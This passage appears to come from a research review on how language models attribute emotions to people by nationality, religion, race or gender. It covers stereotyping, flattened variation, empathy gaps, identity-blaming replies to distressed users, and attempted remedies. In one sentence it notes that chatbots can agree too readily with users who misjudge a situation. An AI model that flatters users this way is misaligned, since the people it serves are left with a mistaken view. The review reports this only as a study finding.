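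Other work confirms that models don't always exaggerate. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that, on political opinions and moral dilemmas, models often gave very similar answers for groups that differed substantially. *SimBench* (2025) found that models predict the answers of specific demographic groups less well than those of the general population. It used the questions on which groups differed most, so the drop in accuracy is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

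For emotions, the size of the gap between groups is the most useful clue, but the nationality studies mostly leave it out. People's emotion ratings vary far more within countries than between them, so if a model answered "shame" for nearly every Chinese persona and almost no American one, its answers would probably exaggerate any real difference.

### Too little variation within groups

The evidence for flattening is more consistent. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected written answers from 3,200 people in the United States who belonged to 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. They compared these answers with those of four models from 2023. On nearly every measure and for nearly every group, 100 answers from a model varied less than 100 answers from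 people. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to fall into only three.

Raising GPT-4's temperature did not make its answers as varied in meaning as people's, even at 1.4, where it began to write nonsense. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards models for producing the most likely text and so leaves less common views underrepresented.

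Later work supports this. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study in which simulated people varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 outcomes. A model's answers can vary too little even when its typical answers are right. In an example from *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), a model chose 33, 50 and 66 most often, as people did, but chose other numbers much less often than people did.

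### Signs of an outsider's view

Wang and colleagues also asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to, for example a white person answering as a Black person. Comparing a model's answers with these imitations is a direct way to recognize a stereotype. If the model's answers are closer to the imitations than to what members write about themselves, the model has probably learned how outsiders imagine the group.

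All four models often failed this test for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect disappeared when the models judged a short text, such as whether a message was offensive, because the persona then made little difference. Naming the emotion in an event is probably more like judging a text than describing one's life or politics, so the result may not carry over to emotion attribution.

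Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, measured caricature without using human answers. They define a caricature as a response that exaggerates what is distinctive about the persona at the expense of the topic. GPT-4 wrote forum comments and interview answers for 15 personas. For comparison, it also wrote topic-only texts, with no particular persona, and persona-only texts, with no topic. A comment counted as a caricature if software could tell it apart from the topic-only texts and its wording was closer to the persona-only texts.

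Non-binary, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had some of the highest scores in both settings. Broad subjects such as health led to more caricature than specific ones. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* measured stereotyped wording and lack of variety in five models, and non-binary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic groups tended to fare worst there too.

GPT-4 may still have stereotyped Asian people, even though its Asian persona had a fairly low caricature score. The score for women was also low, yet when GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no set topic, it praised a new vacuum cleaner. Extra shame would be even harder to detect with this score, because shame is a relevant response to a question about failing an exam.

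### When a religion prescribes the emotion

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues consider the defence that a model might be making an educated guess from Buddhist teaching when it answers "compassion" for a Buddhist. This defence applies more to religion than to nationality or gender, because religions tell their followers which emotions to cultivate. After a death, for example, Christians embrace grief, while Buddhism calls for acceptance.

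Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the models were stereotyping believers and not reasoning from scripture, for two reasons. First, compassion is one of four qualities, known as the Four Immeasurables, that Buddhists try to develop. The models seldom named the other three (love, joy and equanimity), even when they suited the event better than compassion did. Second, Llama 2's answers for Hindus drew on non-violence, but Llama 3's drew on *krodha*, the anger that Hindu teaching discourages, and the models rarely answered with contentment or bliss, which are central to Hinduism.

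The argument about Buddhists has an exception, since Llama2-13b answered "equanimity" for about a fifth of the prompts. The argument about Hindus is stronger and doesn't require a survey of believers. Non-violence and anger can't both be the typical reaction of the same people to the same events, so at least one of the models was wrong.

However, neither argument includes a comparison of the models with real believers. A devout Buddhist may still be furious with a friend who lied, so a model whose answers matched scripture perfectly could be just as wrong about Buddhists as one that relied on a stereotype.

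### What a model should aim for

Better data would show whether a model is accurate, but people also disagree about what its answers should match. One view is that they should match the average response of each group. If Indians and Swedes react differently to an event, a model that attributes the same reaction to both must be wrong about at least one. Kamruzzaman and colleagues partly share this view, since they want models to match how people from each community actually respond.

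A group average can be a poor description of a person. In the invented classroom example, shame is the most common answer in country A, but a model that always gave it would be wrong about 60 people in 100. Any other single answer would be wrong more often, so shame is still the best guess if the model has to guess. Often it doesn't, because it can ask the person or mention several possible feelings.

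Kamruzzaman and colleagues also want models to reflect the variety of responses within a culture. This is the right aim for a survey simulation, in which 100 simulated Indian respondents should disagree about as much as 100 real ones. It is less helpful in a conversation with one person. A model that drew its answers at random in the correct proportions would tell one Indian user that she must feel ashamed and the next that he must feel angry, with no information about either beyond their nationality.

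Critics of this aim can also ask which group's variation the model should reproduce. A young Catholic lawyer in Mumbai belongs to several groups, each with its own spread of answers, and hardly any data exist on people who belong to all of them. Kamruzzaman and colleagues deliberately leave open whether models should suit a broad average user or narrowly defined groups. They argue only that current models are too coarse because they ignore variation within countries.

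A third view is that a model should ignore group identity unless the person makes it relevant. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues come close to this in their ethics statement, which describes each person's emotional experience as unique and warns against using religious frameworks to stereotype individuals. Wang and colleagues argue that putting an identity in a prompt already treats it as an important difference between people. They found that researchers who only want a wide range of answers don't need such prompts. GPT-4's answers varied at least as much when it was given random personas, with details such as a cat's name and a favourite meal, as when it was given a race, gender or age.

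Leaving identity out doesn't produce a neutral person. Cheng and colleagues point out that models asked to write as just "a person" tend towards a Western, white and male perspective. If a model ignores an Indian user's background, it might assign them an American's feelings by default. Turdubaeva and Lee instead recommend that systems infer a user's culture from signals such as location and writing style. Their own results give little support for this, since matching the persona to the writer's country barely improved accuracy.

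The third view seems the most defensible for a conversation with one person, provided that the model asks about the situation instead of falling back on its default. The persona experiments can't show whether a model does this, because their prompts make nationality or religion relevant from the start.

### A study that could decide

To tell stereotypes from real differences, researchers would have to give the same events to many readers from each group and to the model. Liu and Giner-Sorolla's comparison of Chinese and English speakers is a small precedent. With 85 readers, however, an estimated share of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, which is as large as the difference in the invented example. A study would need about 350 readers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference for a single event. It could use fewer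 readers per event if it averaged the results over many events.

The events should be new, ideally taken from diaries kept in all the countries, since models may have seen ISEAR in training. Readers would say what they themselves would feel and could choose several emotions or none. They would answer in their own language, with more than one word for shame and guilt where the language has several. To separate religion from nationality, the study would compare several religions within one country and then repeat the comparison in another.

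Each group should also guess how the others would answer, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. If the differences the model attributes to the groups match outsiders' guesses but not members' own answers, it has reproduced a stereotype. If outsiders' guesses match members' answers, the belief is common and accurate, and reproducing it is an error only if the model exaggerates the difference.

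Researchers would record the model's probability for each emotion, with and without a persona and under several wordings. They should also ask the model how many people in 100 would choose each emotion. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities instead of single answers, the models came much closer to the overall spread of human opinion, though they still exaggerated the differences between groups.

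The researchers could then plot the model's difference between two groups against the human difference, with one point for each event. A slope of 1 would mean that the model gets the size of the differences right on average. A steeper slope would indicate exaggeration, a flat line would mean that the model misses the real differences, and a downward slope would mean that it has them backwards. Chance differences between samples of readers would add noise to the plot. The researchers could split each group's readers into two halves and measure how well one half predicts the other, which is a fair standard for the model. To test whether the model flattens the variation within a group, they would also need to check how often two answers for the same group differ.

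Readers would still be imagining their feelings, and people who believe their nation is prone to shame may imagine more shame than they would feel. The diaries offer a partial check, because the diarists would have recorded what they felt on the day. If readers from a country chose shame much more often than diarists from that country reported it for the same events, the readers' answers would contain some of the stereotype too.

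## Uses, harms and attempted remedies

Many people now talk to chatbots about their feelings, and a chatbot could attribute the wrong emotion to someone because of their nationality or religion. The studies of emotion attribution found such errors in experiments but report no case in which an error harmed a real user. The closest evidence is a test published in November 2026, in which models attributed people's distress to an identity they had mentioned in passing.

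### Documented and possible uses

Emotional support is the best-documented use. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in six European countries and the United States in November 2025. About 20 per cent of participants in France, Germany and the Netherlands had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 59 per cent in the United Kingdom. The participants came from an online panel, so these shares may be too high for the general population. About half of the users wanted help with stress and anxiety, and 41 per cent wanted to process their emotions. Religious people had a better opinion of the tools than non-religious people, with no significant difference between religions.

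The survey doesn't show how often a chatbot knew or guessed a user's background. Users shared 731 of their prompts, but the researchers had asked them to leave out personal details. The survey also covered no country in Asia or Africa, so it reveals little about the people to whom models attribute extra shame or fear.

Interviews in *The Typing Cure* (2024) provide some evidence of the opposite problem. People who had used chatbots for mental health support said the advice often seemed like a translation of a stereotypically American response. This sometimes helped with subjects that their own culture stigmatized, but it was unhelpful when they were in urgent need.

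Turdubaeva and Lee also mention customer service, tutoring and social robots as uses that require emotional sensitivity. Their customer-service example is an assistant that helps front-office staff cope with the emotional demands of their work. A company's system might misread a customer's anger because of the customer's nationality, and a content moderation filter might treat an angry complaint differently depending on who seems to have written it, but both harms are still suppositions.

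Language models have also been used to simulate survey respondents. The persona experiments apply most directly to this use, because the prompt usually states the respondent's background. If a simulation exaggerates how much shame Chinese people feel, the likely harm is that a researcher or company gets a false picture of a whole population, rather than that someone in distress gets a bad reply.

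### How a wrong label could lead to a wrong reply

One of the Chinese events that GPT-4o mislabelled in Turdubaeva and Lee's study was a student's report of anger at being sexually assaulted on a bus while other people only laughed. The model answered fear, sadness or shame, depending on the persona, but never anger.

Anger about an assault includes a judgement that the attacker and the laughing passengers did something wrong. A good reply would agree, and might explain how to report the attack. A system that labelled the message as sadness might only offer comfort. One that labelled it as shame might tell the student that there was nothing to be ashamed of. Such reassurance answers an accusation the student never made and turns the conversation from the attacker's behaviour to the student's self-image.

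*What Users Cannot See* (2026) separates three things that a supportive reply can do: soothe the person, reframe their view of what happened, or endorse that view. It measures these in nearly 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts, with the model answering by default, as a friend or as a therapist. A reply could soothe the student well without endorsing a correct view of the assault. Chatbots can agree too readily with a user who has misjudged a situation, but trying to change this student's view would be a mistake.

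Turdubaeva and Lee documented only the wrong label. They did not ask GPT-4o to reply to the student, and a chatbot normally replies without first choosing one of seven emotions. A model that answers "shame" on a forced-choice test might still condemn the assault in a conversation. The description also contains no angry words, and a furious user would probably write some. The risk seems highest when a message is short and flat in tone, or when one program labels the emotion and another uses the label to choose a reply.

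### Explaining distress by identity

In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how models reply to people in distress. They collected English social-media posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or loneliness whose writers had not mentioned their race, religion, immigration status or similar identities. They then added only an opening sentence to each post, such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm White". Six models answered each version. Another model judged whether a reply presented the identity as a cause of the distress when the post did not. A researcher checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 49.

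Gemini 3.8 Flash blamed the writer's identity in 4.6 per cent of its replies to marginalized writers in one collection of posts and 8.7 per cent in another. For majority identities, such as white or Christian, the figures were 0.5 and 0.3 per cent. The rates were highest for immigrants, at 14 and 34 per cent. No model exceeded 1.6 per cent for Muslims, so this test gives little sign of a religious stereotype. The test named no nationalities.

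One example comes close to the feared mechanism. A woman with suicidal thoughts wrote that she was worried about her husband's reaction. When the added sentence identified her as straight, the model wrote that she seemed ashamed of her emotions. When it identified her as bisexual, the model wrote about shame over her bisexuality, although nothing in her post suggested she was ashamed of it.

Goel and colleagues call this compassionate othering, a term from research on how medical students wrote about refugee patients. The reply is sympathetic but attributes the person's suffering to their group. Ordinary safety tests would probably miss it, because the models recognized suicide risk and recommended crisis services about equally often for marginalized and majority writers. The six models also did it more often when marginalized writers posted about loneliness without mentioning suicide, in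 5.8 per cent of replies, compared with 1.9 per cent for suicidal posts from the same forum.

The people who wrote the posts never saw these replies, so the study can't show how the replies would have made them feel. Some of the explanations might have been correct, since many immigrants worry about their legal status.

### Weaker emotions across group lines

A model could also choose the right emotion but underestimate its strength. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) gave four models from 2024 a persona and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly another person felt a named emotion in each of 6,050 events. The persona and the other person each had a race or ethnicity, a nationality or a religion. The events came from a newer English collection modelled on ISEAR.

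For every pairing of a persona with another person's group, the researchers averaged the ratings over all events. Their gap score is:

gap = (average for same-group pairs − average for different-group pairs) ÷ standard deviation of all the pair averages

A positive score means that the model predicted stronger emotions for members of the persona's own group.

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
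|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 |

All of these gaps are statistically significant except the religious ones for Mistral and Llama-3.1-70B. The scores are in standard deviations of each model's averages, so a model whose averages hardly vary could have a high score with a tiny gap in points. Llama-3.1-8B's nationality gap was large on either measure. Its averages had a standard deviation of 12.25 points, so its score of 2.40 equals about 29 points out of 100. Among all pairs of nationalities, it gave the lowest rating when a Palestinian persona judged an Israeli's emotions.

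The persona instructions caused part of this. The default instruction was "You are" followed by the identity. When Hou and colleagues used the stricter wordings from the nationality experiments, Llama-3.1-8B's gap for nationality rose from 2.4 to about 3.8. An ordinary chatbot has no assigned nationality, so the result matters more for simulated respondents and for companion characters with a national or religious background. The study compares the ratings only with each other, so it doesn't show whether the models underestimated the feelings of outsiders or overestimated those of the persona's own group.

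### Giving the model cultural information

The simplest remedy is to tell the model where a person comes from. Turdubaeva and Lee tried this with DeepSeek-V3, stating the origin country of each event. Average accuracy for each of the 15 origin countries changed by no more than one percentage point, and accuracy on Chinese events stayed at 63 per cent. Accuracy fell by 17 or 18 points for two personas judging Austrian events, but it changed by no more than four points for any other combination of persona and country, so a technical fault is a more likely cause than culture. Turdubaeva and Lee report only accuracy, so DeepSeek-V3 may have given different wrong answers when given the country.

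*Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (Liu, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) tested four richer prompts against a baseline on 462 Reddit posts by people from Arab, Chinese, German and Jewish backgrounds. The baseline told the model to answer as a Reddit user. The first richer prompt told it to play someone from the writer's culture, and the second gave it guidelines based on a standard checklist for cross-cultural counselling. The third pointed out the cultural references in the post, which people from that culture had marked by hand. The fourth combined the other three. OpenAI's o3-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5 for emotional support and cultural awareness, and the table shows the averages in that order.

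| Prompt | Aya-Expanse-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit user | 4.58 / 3.37 | 4.15 / 3.12 | 4.00 / 3.24 |
| Same culture | 4.58 / 3.51 | 4.07 / 3.26 | 3.99 / 3.61 |
| Guidelines | 4.76 / 3.69 | 4.44 / 3.30 | 4.41 / 3.49 |
| Marked references | 4.79 / 3.59 | 4.36 / 3.34 | 4.35 / 3.44 |
| All three | 4.85 / 4.16 | 4.18 / 3.53 | 4.31 / 3.77 |

Asking the models to play someone from the same culture did not improve emotional support. It improved cultural awareness slightly. For Llama, this improvement was larger than with either the guidelines or the marked references, although Liu and colleagues state that role-play did worse than both. The combined prompt gave the highest cultural awareness on average but barely improved replies to German posts, except Aya's. When people from each culture compared the replies for cultural awareness, they always preferred those from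 one of the two prompts that included the marked references.

These scores reward a reply for showing knowledge of a culture, which differs from understanding the person. In one example, a 17-year-old from Sudan asked whether boxing might help with his anger, since stigma ruled out therapy. The adapted reply told him that Arab cultures expect men to be stoic, which he had not mentioned. A judge looking for cultural knowledge would approve, but Goel and colleagues designed their test to catch unsupported assumptions about a person's group.

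Goel and colleagues tried a different kind of guideline, developed with a clinician, for how models should acknowledge what a person had disclosed, check their safety and direct them to help. The share of replies that blamed a marginalized identity fell from 1.9 to 0.3 per cent in one collection and from 3.6 to 0.8 per cent in the other. The models also mentioned identity less overall, so the guideline may have removed some helpful references too.

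### Changing the language or the training

A developer could also have the model work in the user's language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compared this with asking for an English answer from a "native speaker" of that language. The study used 600 questions about personal relationships, 12 languages besides English, and eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The native-speaker personas' answers used more friendly words than the native-language answers, but gave less attention to the other person's feelings and recommended confrontation more often.

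In one example, someone's boyfriend always answered criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's reply in Korean explained the hurt and expressed the hope that he would not take it as an attack. When the same model wrote in English using the persona of a Korean speaker, its reply included a demand that he take responsibility. Won and Hu did not ask real Korean speakers which reply they preferred. Still, a developer who tests a chatbot with English personas can't assume that it will behave the same way in Korean.

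Studies disagree on whether models are more accurate in English or in other languages. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of general cultural tasks in 14 languages, a model answered 44 per cent of the questions correctly in the original language and 36 per cent in English translation. Belay and colleagues and Dai and colleagues mostly found that models were more accurate in English on questions about emotions, but they had translated their questions from English. The results may differ partly because models do better on the original wording than on a translation.

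Even when the prompt language changes the emotions in a model's answer, it may not change them as psychologists would expect. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) tested whether models would rate calm, pleasant feelings more highly when prompted in East Asian languages. The ratings were slightly higher in English than in Chinese.

There is little evidence on training with local data. *Affective-CARA* (2025) cites a study of English and Spanish emotion words in which models improved after training on culturally specific data from native speakers. Dai and colleagues' results also suggest that multilingual training helps. Aya-Vision-8B, a small model built for many languages, answered correctly on 38 per cent of the Japanese written situations, compared with 30 per cent for the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude did far better in English, and the models differ in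 too many ways to attribute the result to training alone. Neither study measured whether local data reduces stereotypes about shame or guilt.

A model could also screen replies for stereotypes before anyone sees them. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) tested how well models recognize stereotypes from the United States, the Netherlands and China, and found that they applied the label "stereotype" too often. Such a filter might therefore block harmless replies.

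A system could also return several emotions with probabilities. If it gave the assault report a 40 per cent chance of shame and a 35 per cent chance of anger, the narrow gap would be a good reason to ask the student instead of assuming shame. The decision models that Piccolo and colleagues tested can produce such probabilities, but the studies of national personas did not test this remedy.

### Guessing a user's culture

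Turdubaeva and Lee propose that systems infer a user's culture from signals such as location. The interviews in *The Typing Cure* give this proposal some support, since a chatbot that ignores culture may give American advice by default. But the benefit would probably be small, because matching personas to writers' countries helped little.

The signals are also unreliable. When Liu and colleagues collected German posts, they had to discard some whose writers lived in Germany but were not culturally German. The replies about immigrants show that a single sentence about identity can lead a model to invent an explanation. If the system instead guesses without telling the user, the user may not know why the reply seems odd and can't correct the guess.

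Turdubaeva and Lee also suggest letting users describe their own background. This avoids a hidden guess about who they are, but the model can still stereotype them. The teenager from Sudan mentioned that therapy carries a stigma for him, and a chatbot can take that into account without assuming how Sudanese men feel.

### Emotion recognition in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data", such as faces, voices and movements. The Act bans these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and classifies their other permitted uses as high-risk.

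Inferring an emotion from the content of a written message falls outside this definition. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, confirm this but count the way a person types as biometric data. The rules on emotion recognition could therefore cover a voice assistant that inferred the student's anger from tone of voice, but would not cover a chatbot that inferred it from the same words in writing.
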